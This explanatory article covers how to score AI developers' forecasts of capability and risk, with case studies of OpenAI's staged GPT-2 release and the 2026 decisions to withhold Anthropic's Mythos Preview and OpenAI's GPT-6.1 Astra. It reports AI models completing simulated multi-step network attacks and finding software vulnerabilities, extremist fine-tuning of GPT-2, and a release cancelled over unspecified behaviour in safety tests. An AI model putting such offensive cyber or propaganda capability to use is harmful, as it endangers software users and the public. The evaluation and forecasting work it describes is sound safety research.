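# Scoring AI developers' judgment from their past predictions of capability and risk

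## What does it mean to score an AI developer's judgment?

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have to decide whether to release a model before anybody knows what people will do with it. They base this decision partly on their own predictions. Some are capability forecasts, which are predictions that AI will be able to do a given thing by a given time. Others are risk claims about how likely or severe the harm from a model is, and these can be warnings (the model may do serious harm) or reassurances (its risk is low). Scoring a developer's judgment means checking how accurate such predictions were once the outcomes are known.

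Developers' judgment is worth scoring because any one of them can release a powerful model without asking the others. Several companies can each build a model of roughly the same power but disagree about how dangerous it is. If four hold back and a fifth releases its model, the caution of the four does little to prevent harm, so much depends on whether the fifth has judged the danger correctly.

### The unilateralist's curse

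Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model a group of well-meaning actors, each of whom can take an action that affects everyone. Nobody knows the action's true value. Each actor estimates it with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. When the true value is negative, nobody should act, but the action still happens if even one actor overestimates its value by enough.

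Suppose five companies each hold a model whose release would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Their estimates of that value have normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1. One draw might give estimates of −1.9, −1.2, −0.8, −0.4 and +0.3. The average is −0.8, which is close to the truth, but each company acts on its own estimate, so four hold the model back and the fifth releases it in good faith.

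A single company wrongly estimates a positive value with probability 1 − F(1), about 16%, where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. All five companies avoid this mistake with probability 0.84^5, about 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one releases. With N companies, that chance is P = 1 − F(−V*)^N, which is about one half for four companies and approaches 1 as N grows. Auctions have the same structure, because the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

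Nobody in this model is greedy or biased towards optimism. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013, working paper) treats optimism bias as a separate problem, because it can lead even a lone actor to go ahead with something bad. Commercial interest is also a separate problem, and both would add to the 58%.

The 2016 paper offers several ways to avoid the curse. Actors who know about it can demand a wider margin before they act. If the true values themselves follow a standard normal distribution, each of four actors should wait for an estimate above 1, while a lone actor would need only a positive one. The actors can also take a majority vote or let one member of the group decide. The paper's example is the tallest member. This arbitrary rule does surprisingly well because height is unrelated to optimism, but it gives no protection if the tallest member has poor judgment.

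Bostrom and colleagues give every actor the same spread of error, but there is no reason to think AI companies are so alike. If the true value stays at −1, a company whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 wrongly favours release about 2% of the time, while one with a standard deviation of 2 does so about 31% of the time. In a group of four of the careful companies and one of the erratic ones, at least one company releases in about 37% of cases, and the erratic company is among those releasing in more than four fifths of them. It therefore matters a lot which companies are erratic, and a record of past predictions might show this in a way that a company's confidence can't.

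One objection to this argument is that plenty of progress came from people who acted against their peers' views. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a "backtest" of their principle on history might not favour it. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* starts from that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the lone actors who turned out well and forget the failures. Nobody can settle this from famous cases, either in history or at AI companies, so a track record has to include all of a forecaster's resolved predictions.

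### Forecasts, decisions and luck

Before calculating a score, an evaluator needs to distinguish between how accurate a forecast was, how good the decision based on it was, and how lucky the outcome was.

Suppose a company estimates a 5% chance of serious misuse if it releases a model today. The misuse would cause a loss of 100 units. Delaying for three months would lose 2 units and give the company time to remove the danger. The expected loss from releasing now is 5 units, so the company should wait. If the 5% is right, an immediate release would do no harm in 19 cases out of 20, and an observer who could see both outcomes would usually find that the delay was unnecessary. Waiting would still be a good decision. A rival with the same model and the same estimate that released at once would be deciding badly, even though it would very probably cause no harm.

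People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still shifted with the outcome.

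The sample of twenty students was tiny, but the result has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. The gap was smaller but still present among people who said outcomes should not count.

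Baron and Hershey's last experiment is closest to the question of whom to trust. They asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate choose a deck for them to draw a card from, with $20 for each of them if the card was red. In one version, the classmate first picks a "mystery" deck of unknown composition and then switches to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. Switching is a slight mistake after a red card from the mystery deck, which is a sign that the deck holds more red cards, but it is sensible after a black one. So the classmate who lost had chosen better than the one who won. When the classmate won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate make the next decision and 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

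Outcomes can still be evidence of how good a decision was, and Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which they are. An observer who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can reasonably treat a disaster as a hint that the decision was careless, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead. Outcomes over a series of similar decisions also reveal something about the underlying odds. Outsiders who judge an AI developer are often in the first situation, since the company has test results it did not publish. They are rarely in the second, because releases of really dangerous models are few and no two are much alike.

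### Turning predictions into scores

A forecaster can be scored only after a prediction resolves, meaning that someone has determined whether the predicted event happened by a stated date, according to a stated criterion. "AI will soon transform science" never resolves because it provides neither. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) similarly argues that a forecast date for AI progress is meaningful only if an observer could tell when AI reaches the target and if the measurements along the way are comparable with one another.

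The usual measure for predictions that do resolve is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system" by announcing whatever would earn the best mark instead of what they believed. Squaring the error removes that incentive. If someone believes an event has probability p and announces q, their expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The announcement affects only the second term, which is zero when q equals p. A forecaster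 who believes 70% and says 70% expects a score of 0.21. Saying 90% to sound decisive raises this to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if a forecaster can expect the best score only by reporting their true belief. Many natural-looking rules are not strictly proper. Without the squaring, for instance, our forecaster could lower their expected penalty from 0.42 to 0.30 by claiming certainty instead of honestly reporting 70%.

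The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which is also strictly proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) gives two forecasting platforms as examples, Good Judgment Open, which uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, which uses the log score. The choice of rule makes little difference for everyday questions but a large one for catastrophes. Suppose one company put the chance of a disaster at 1%, another put it at 0.01%, and the disaster happened. Their Brier scores would be nearly equal, at 0.9801 and 0.9998, but their log scores would be 4.6 and 9.2. A company that had declared the disaster impossible would have an infinitely bad log score. If the disaster didn't happen, both rules would score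 the first two companies almost equally, so it would take many such predictions to tell them apart.

A single score reveals little about what kind of mistake a forecaster makes. Checking calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, helps identify it. Events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way. When the forecasters gave rain a probability of 80% or more, it rained about half the time. They could tell wetter days from drier ones but were far too confident, a fault that a forecaster can correct.

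Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days can forecast 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated without looking at the sky. Gneiting and Raftery therefore want forecasts to be sharp as well, with probabilities as close to 0 or 1 as calibration allows. Brier's example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. On today's scale, which halves the scores from his 0-to-2 version, the forecasts score about 0.10 and a constant 30% scores 0.21, and the difference measures the forecaster's skill.

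Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same set of situations. An AI company that predicts only that its next model will beat its last one can score very well without showing useful judgment. A rival that tries to predict the date of the first major AI-assisted cyberattack will score worse, but may well be the better forecaster.

### The prevented-harm problem

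Unlike a rain forecast, a prediction that an AI model will cause harm may affect whether the harm happens. The prevented-harm problem is that when a developer warns that a model is dangerous, the developer or somebody else may take precautions, and if no harm follows, the outcome does not show whether the warning was right.

The more a company's precautions reduce a risk, the less a harmless outcome reveals about whether the warning that prompted them was right. Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 50% chance of causing serious harm if released freely, or nearly safe, with a 1% chance. If the company releases it freely and no serious harm follows, the observer should lower the probability that the model was dangerous from 50% to about 34%. If the company instead takes precautions that remove nine tenths of the risk, the chance of no serious harm is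 95% for a dangerous model and 99.9% for a nearly safe one. Seeing no harm should then lower the observer's probability only from 50% to about 49%.

The year 2000 computer bug is the familiar case outside AI. Old programs stored years as two digits, and experts warned of widespread failures. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little broke. A Manhattan Institute commentary counts the episode among mistaken prophecies of high-tech doom, but grants that the story was specific enough to be proved wrong. Others think the repairs prevented the failures. *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)*, on the blog Unintended Consequences, suggests looking at the countries that prepared less. If they fared as well as the countries that spent heavily, the repairs mattered less than their defenders think.

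A similar comparison is sometimes possible in AI, when a rival releases a model that is about as capable but has fewer safeguards. The standard example is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 while others built their own versions. The comparison is never perfect, because the rival's model comes out later, when people have had time to prepare.

A developer can also make its warning easier to check by giving two probabilities, one for harm if it releases the model as it stands and one for harm if it adds safeguards first. Whichever it does, the forecast for that choice can be checked against what happens, though the other stays untested. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends such conditional questions for a different reason, because a decision maker who knows only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about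 whether a given action would change that chance.

The problem affects warnings more than reassurances. People who heed a warning may prevent the harm that would have shown it was right, whereas a false reassurance can end in visible harm. A simple count of predictions that came true will therefore tend to favor developers who said there was nothing to worry about, at least until something goes wrong.

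### Whose judgment, and what existing ratings measure

An AI developer's predictions come from different people, and each should be attributed to whoever made it. The company publishes risk claims in its system cards, the documents that report a model's tests and risk assessment at launch. Its chief executive makes predictions in interviews and essays, often much bolder ones, and its safety staff have estimates that the company may never publish. If the safety team put the risk at 10% and the chief executive overruled it, a good outcome is little evidence of the executive's skill and shouldn't count as a mistake by the team. The forecasts that matter most for trust in release decisions are those of the person with the final say, and outsiders often can't tell who that is.

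Existing ratings of AI companies mostly measure safety policies and practices rather than judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the written safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company commits to identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rate companies on a wider range of safety practices.

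Such grades are useful because a company with an independent risk officer and a binding rule for pausing depends less on any one person's forecast. But they grade procedure, so a company could meet all 65 criteria and still be badly wrong about what its next model will do, and a company with a thin policy might employ excellent forecasters. Stelling and colleagues note that they check only whether a commitment is on paper, and that a company's practice may differ.

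Their findings do show why predictions are so hard to extract from these documents. Most of the companies reserve their discretion with phrases like "may consider", and the policies often leave unclear who can veto a release. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm they would accept. They tend to use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. If a company set its limit at, say, a 1% chance per year of an incident with a hundred deaths, it would be making a numerical risk claim each time it declared a model within the limit.

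## What does the staged release of GPT-2 show about OpenAI's judgment?

OpenAI's 2019 warning about its text-generating model GPT-2 was as vague as the safety policies described above. OpenAI gave no probability or date and didn't define how much misuse would count as serious. But the warning is old enough to check, and OpenAI published an unusual amount of evidence about it. The episode is also the obvious precedent for later decisions to hold back a model, such as Anthropic's 2026 decision on Claude Mythos Preview.

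### From the announcement to the full release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, and OpenAI had trained it on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

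OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed four possible malicious uses of such models: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published only a small version with 124 million parameters (it first counted 117 million) and withheld the full model, the training code and the data. It called this an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing, but believed that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give people time to discuss the implications of such systems.

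The press reported that OpenAI had built an AI "too dangerous to release". The Next Web traced this story to an email that OpenAI sent to selected journalists before the announcement, half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they had not known the model to be dangerous but weren't sure it was safe, and that they were more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2. Six months later, the full headline of IFLScience's *The creators of this fake news generator* still attributed the words "too dangerous to release" to OpenAI.

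OpenAI made a hedged claim about a whole class of models, which headlines turned into a confident claim that one model, GPT-2, was "too dangerous to release." Scoring the headline mostly measures the journalists' judgment, although OpenAI did choose how to brief them.

In the February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and gave no plan to release the larger versions in steps. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published a version with 355 million parameters. It used the term to mean publishing a family of models gradually, with time after each step to study the effects. A version with 774 million parameters followed in August, and the full model in November.

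### What OpenAI found out in nine months

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch studied whether people found GPT-2's writing credible. In their early work, a person selected the model's better continuations of a New York Times article. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged such articles credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles.

A propagandist who wants thousands of articles can't pick the best ones by hand, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study without human selection. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the episode, includes the results. Each of the three larger models generated 300 stories from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece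 and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The gap between the two largest, about 0.06 of a point on the original four-point scale, was not statistically significant. Some readers noticed problems, including one whose story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but none of them suggested that the author wasn't human.

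OpenAI justified releasing the full model partly by the small gap in credibility between it and the 774-million-parameter model. This was a sensible argument for the final release, since the smaller model was already public and the full one seemed to add little. It is a weaker argument that either model was safe, because people found the text from both fairly credible. The study also used a single news story, so it doesn't show whether the full model would have been better at other tasks, such as imitating a particular person's emails.

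At the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie asked whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 for their own purposes. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on four small collections of text: manifestos by white supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writings, and Marxist-Leninist writings. They then had each version complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is" about 50 times. The outputs used the vocabulary of their sources and mostly kept to the intended ideology. There were exceptions. For example, the white supremacist version produced a passage calling for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one manifesto quoted arguments in order to refute them. The researchers showed that somebody could make propaganda with GPT-2, but they did not test whether the propaganda would persuade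 anyone or whether any extremist group wanted to use it.

OpenAI also built a detector that could tell the full model's text from human writing with about 95% accuracy. If a model wrote 100 of a forum's 10,000 posts, and the detector was right 95% of the time about both human and machine-written posts, it would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. OpenAI had said in August that a working system might need accuracy of 99.9% or more, and it conceded in November that 95% was not enough to rely on a detector alone. Short texts were harder to classify. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an earlier and simpler detector fell to 76%.

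The most direct evidence about the warning came from watching for misuse. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential attackers into people with few skills, people able to build tools such as spam bots, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. They monitored forums where the first two groups gather. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, probably because of the media coverage, but the discussion had declined by mid-May, and nobody seemed to be writing code for it. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that threats from these groups were "not as immediate as we previously thought". In its November announcement, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

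This evidence has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI could not monitor the best-funded attackers, who were also the most able to misuse the model, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Second, OpenAI was collecting evidence about its own decision. Its outside partners needed its written approval to publish, though the agreement allowed it to refuse only on safety grounds. Still, a developer trying to make itself look wise would not have invented the main finding, which was that OpenAI had overestimated how soon a threat would arrive.

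### Outsiders build their own versions

The day after the announcement, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard wrote that he expected others to need at least a couple of months to replicate GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), he calculated that renting 80 graphics processors for a month would cost about $50,000 and that trial and error might double the bill.

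Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, tried first. In June, Leahy trained a model of the same size in about a week, on hardware more powerful than OpenAI's, and planned to publish it, but decided against it after talking to other researchers. The model also turned out to be much worse than GPT-2. In an *Addendum* to the original posts, Leahy reported that it had a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, a test of how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2 (lower is better). Leahy doubted that the model was even as dangerous as the small version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had already released.

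Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated GPT-2 in August. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes a model with the full 1.5 billion parameters that did about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, donated by Google, and published the model for anyone to download.

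Howard's forecast was good on cost and timing, and OpenAI's head start lasted about six months. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and most of them kept their largest models private. The two students released theirs because they thought a public model would help people defend themselves against fake text. This is close to the situation that Bostrom and colleagues describe, where the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone.

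From August onwards, withholding GPT-2 could do very little to keep such a model away from attackers, but OpenAI waited until November. It acknowledged that others had released larger models in the meantime, and said it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. By then, it was waiting more to set a precedent than because of the danger of GPT-2.

### What critics and defenders said at the time

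Few of OpenAI's critics offered a competing forecast of misuse. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Anima Anandkumar, in a post quoted by Packt Hub, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its results harder to reproduce. Others suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity. Someone could agree with these complaints about exaggeration and scientific norms and still expect people to misuse GPT-2.

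Cohen told MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. The idea was that a model is the best detector of its own writing, so defenders need access to it. OpenAI's experiments are partial evidence against this. Its best detector was built on RoBERTa, a public model of a different design, which did better than a GPT-2 model of the same size. In May, OpenAI had also published about 250,000 text samples from each version of GPT-2, so outsiders could train detectors without having the model. But they would have needed the model to prepare for fine-tuned versions, which were the hardest to detect.

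Some people defended the decision outright. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake text was easier to produce than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth. Howard was torn, reasoning that releasing the model would bring malicious use sooner but withholding it would leave the public with fewer defences and less understanding. Howard was "sure it will be used maliciously", a much more confident prediction than OpenAI's.

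Others, including Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay did little in this case but might be useful as a precedent. Huyen thought it had little effect because the model was so easy to replicate.

### Grading the warning

Whether OpenAI was right depends on the claim being graded. Its warning can be split into four claims, although OpenAI never separated them this clearly.

The prediction that **people would misuse GPT-2 itself at scale** did not come true, as far as anyone could see. By November 2019, OpenAI had found people discussing misuse but no actual misuse. Jack Clark (2024), who was OpenAI's policy director at the time of the release, wrote in *Import AI 375* that the harms on OpenAI's list mostly came with much better systems that appeared far later.

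**OpenAI predicted that people would misuse GPT-2's successors.** It listed misleading news, impersonation, fake posts, and spam and phishing, and Clark concluded that all of these happened. But Clark found the effects less significant than OpenAI had expected, at least by 2024, and thought the most disruptive use of language models had been one OpenAI didn't list, the mass production of low-grade content to make money online. So OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse it listed but seems to have overestimated their severity. This conclusion is provisional, because Clark gives no figures for AI-written spam, propaganda or fraud, and models have become far more capable since 2024.

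**The field needed norms for releasing models.** OpenAI wrote that the AI community would "eventually need to tackle" the question of release norms, and the community did. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator, Grover, in stages, and Hugging Face held back some of its models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) listed staged release among the standard methods, while noting that people still disagreed about it. OpenAI deserves only modest credit for this forecast because it worked to make the prediction come true, for example by hosting discussions on publication norms. It is unclear whether such norms prevent harm. Stability AI planned a gradual release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but somebody leaked the model 12 days after the first step.

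**A delay would help.** Nobody has shown that the delay helped. It did achieve its immediate aim, since about six months passed before anybody published a comparable model, and researchers used the time to study detection and misuse. But if few people were going to misuse GPT-2, the delay could hardly have prevented much misuse, so the verdict on the first claim limits how much credit OpenAI can take here. The delay may also have backfired, as Clark suspects that withholding the model led to more replications because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong.

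OpenAI gave no probabilities, so it has no Brier score. A made-up example shows how much the choice of claim would matter if it had given them. Suppose one forecaster gave each claim a 70% chance of being true, another gave each claim 10%, and a judge accepted the verdicts above and ignored severity.

| Claim | Outcome | Score for 70% | Score for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People would misuse GPT-2 at scale | No | 0.49 | 0.01 |
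| People would misuse its successors | Yes | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| The field would take up release norms | Yes | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| A delay would reduce harm | Unresolved | none | none |

The worried forecaster did badly if a judge looks only at GPT-2, but the unworried forecaster did far worse if the judge looks only at its successors. Averaging the three resolved claims gives the worried forecaster a score of 0.22, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. But that average depends on an arbitrary choice about how to count the claims. Counting the four kinds of misuse of successors as separate predictions improves it to 0.16, even though the forecaster's judgment is the same. The four were not independent, because they all depended on language models becoming better and easier to use.

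The first claim matters most for deciding whether to release GPT-2, and OpenAI's fears on that point did not come true. Waiting a few months to learn more was still reasonable given what OpenAI knew in February, because it did not know how people would use the model and could reverse a delay but not a release. The case for waiting was much weaker from August, when a similar model was public.

### Did the precautions prevent the harm?

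OpenAI's caution may have been the reason nobody misused GPT-2 at scale. This is the prevented-harm problem, but it is milder here than in most cases because the precautions ended. Anyone could download a comparable model from August 2019 and GPT-2 itself from November. If the model had been dangerous, it should have caused harm after that, unless the delay had given people time to prepare.

OpenAI's preparations were modest. Its detector was too inaccurate to be used alone, and OpenAI published it knowing that attackers could use it to learn how to avoid detection. If the delay removed a tenth of the risk, the observer in the earlier example, who thinks the model equally likely to be dangerous or nearly safe, would have a 55% chance of seeing no harm from a dangerous model and about a 99% chance from a nearly safe one. When no harm appears, the observer should lower the probability that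 the model was dangerous from 50% to about 36%. That is close to the 34% for a free release and well below the 49% for strong precautions.

Poor visibility is a bigger problem than prevention. If observers would notice serious misuse only half the time, because governments and criminals hide what they do, the probability should fall only to about 44%. The lack of observed serious misuse after GPT-2's release is therefore some evidence against the warning, but weaker evidence than it seems. Better monitoring would have made that evidence stronger.

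### Was OpenAI right but early?

Clark's retrospective is the fullest assessment of the episode by a participant. Clark defends the general picture, arguing that forecasts based on a good understanding of the technology will eventually come true, but criticizes the details, saying that people in AI have a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms. Clark compares this to the traders' saying that a market can stay irrational longer than an investor can stay solvent.

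Clark attributes the mistake to OpenAI's staff asking what an evil version of OpenAI would do with GPT-2, when very few attackers had OpenAI's skills and money. Misuse became common only once companies offered tools that anyone could operate, such as ChatGPT. Clark also admits that OpenAI had tested only some of its fears. It had compared synthetic news articles with real ones but had run no experiment to support its claim about impersonation.

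OpenAI had corrected part of this mistake by November 2019. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages, but that an easy public interface could one day let unskilled people misuse such models. They called this a substantial threat whose timing was hard to predict. On Clark's account, the threat developed roughly as they described. OpenAI's forecast after nine months of research was therefore better than its February forecast. That improvement counts in favour of its judgment, but a grade based only on the original warning would not reflect it.

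Clark is not a neutral judge, because Clark co-wrote the February announcement and by 2024 worked at Anthropic and was using the episode to argue against some proposed AI regulations, such as requiring a licence to develop AI systems. Dario Amodei, who also signed the announcement, now runs Anthropic. Much of the credit or blame for the GPT-2 decision belongs to people who have since left OpenAI, so the decision is weak evidence about how OpenAI decides things today.

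The "right but early" defence could also excuse almost any warning. If a certain kind of AI misuse has a 10% chance each year of becoming widespread for the first time, the chance that it has happened is 41% after five years and 88% after twenty. Someone who predicts it without giving a date will probably be right eventually, even if they know nothing about AI.

Putting dates on forecasts removes this advantage. Suppose that in 2019 two forecasters each gave the probability that the misuse would become widespread by the end of three different years. One said 50% by 2020, 80% by 2022 and 95% by 2024. The other said 5%, 30% and 70% for the same years. If the misuse became widespread in 2023, the first would have an average Brier score of 0.30 and the second 0.06, even though both expected it to happen eventually. Predicting it too early counts as an error, and the error is larger the more confident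 the forecaster was.

OpenAI's warning deserves more credit than a vague prediction because it could have proved wrong. OpenAI described specific misuses of language models and expected the models to keep improving as developers used more data and computing power. If language models had stopped improving in 2019, or if nobody had used them for spam and fake news, the warning would have looked wrong by 2024. OpenAI foresaw more than the many academics who thought at the time that GPT-2 was nothing special.

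But a release decision concerns one model at one time, so in judging it, being early is much the same as being wrong. Keeping GPT-2 private could not stop people from misusing a better model several years later, or even keep models like GPT-2 scarce. Clark estimates that training one cost perhaps $100,000 in 2019 and about $250 in 2024, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, puts the later figure at around $20. The defence supports OpenAI's view of where the technology was going and its argument that developers should start practising careful release before they needed it, but not the fear that GPT-2 itself was the model to worry about.

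## Were the decisions to hold back models in 2026 borne out?

The worry about GPT-2 proved misplaced, but developers had better evidence of danger when they held back models again in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in safety tests. Outsiders have been able to check much of what Anthropic said about its model, but almost nothing of what OpenAI said.

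Anthropic called its programme Project Glasswing. About 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software, so they could fix them before attackers had a similar tool. On 2 June, Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 more partners. A week later, it released a slightly stronger model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners, and Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale.

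### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic made separate claims about the model's capability, the harm it might do and how soon other companies would catch up.

The capability claim was the most specific. Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), stated that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and called Mythos Preview a leap in these skills. The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human guidance.

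The claim about harm was much vaguer. Anthropic warned that if such capabilities spread to people who were not committed to using them safely, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", and cyberattacks could become much more frequent and destructive. It gave no probability, date or amount of damage, and it was describing what might happen without the necessary safeguards.

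In April, Anthropic wrote only that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread. On 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have "Mythos-class" models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic also said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Its eventual goal was to let users deploy equally capable models safely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the press, much as in 2019, and does not appear in the announcement. Fortune, for example, used it in a photo caption for *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), its report on the June launch.

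### Was the model as capable as Anthropic said?

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then work out how to exploit it, for instance to run their own code on somebody else's machine. The evidence for Anthropic's claim is strong on exploiting flaws and mixed on finding them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

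AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview alongside GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public, and reported both sets of results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The comparison confused many people because Mythos Preview had two versions. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the independent research group Epoch AI, explains that some testers had used an early version and that Glasswing partners received a stronger one in April.

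| | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, April version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack | none | 3 of 10 | none |
| Position on Epoch AI's index of cyber skill | close to GPT-5.5 | about 7 months ahead of trend | 2 to 3 months ahead of trend |

Ten attempts are too few to separate the models with confidence. If the April version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview would still have a lead at least as large as six successes to three about 18% of the time by chance. Epoch AI's index is better evidence because it combines about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. The index had risen roughly linearly since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with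 a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The interval for GPT-5.5 was 1 to 5 months. Although the intervals overlap, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws and much better than GPT-5.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated from earlier models that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had been doubling every eight months. It shortened this estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat even that faster trend by a wide margin. Anthropic was therefore right that something had changed, although OpenAI's model was part of the same change.

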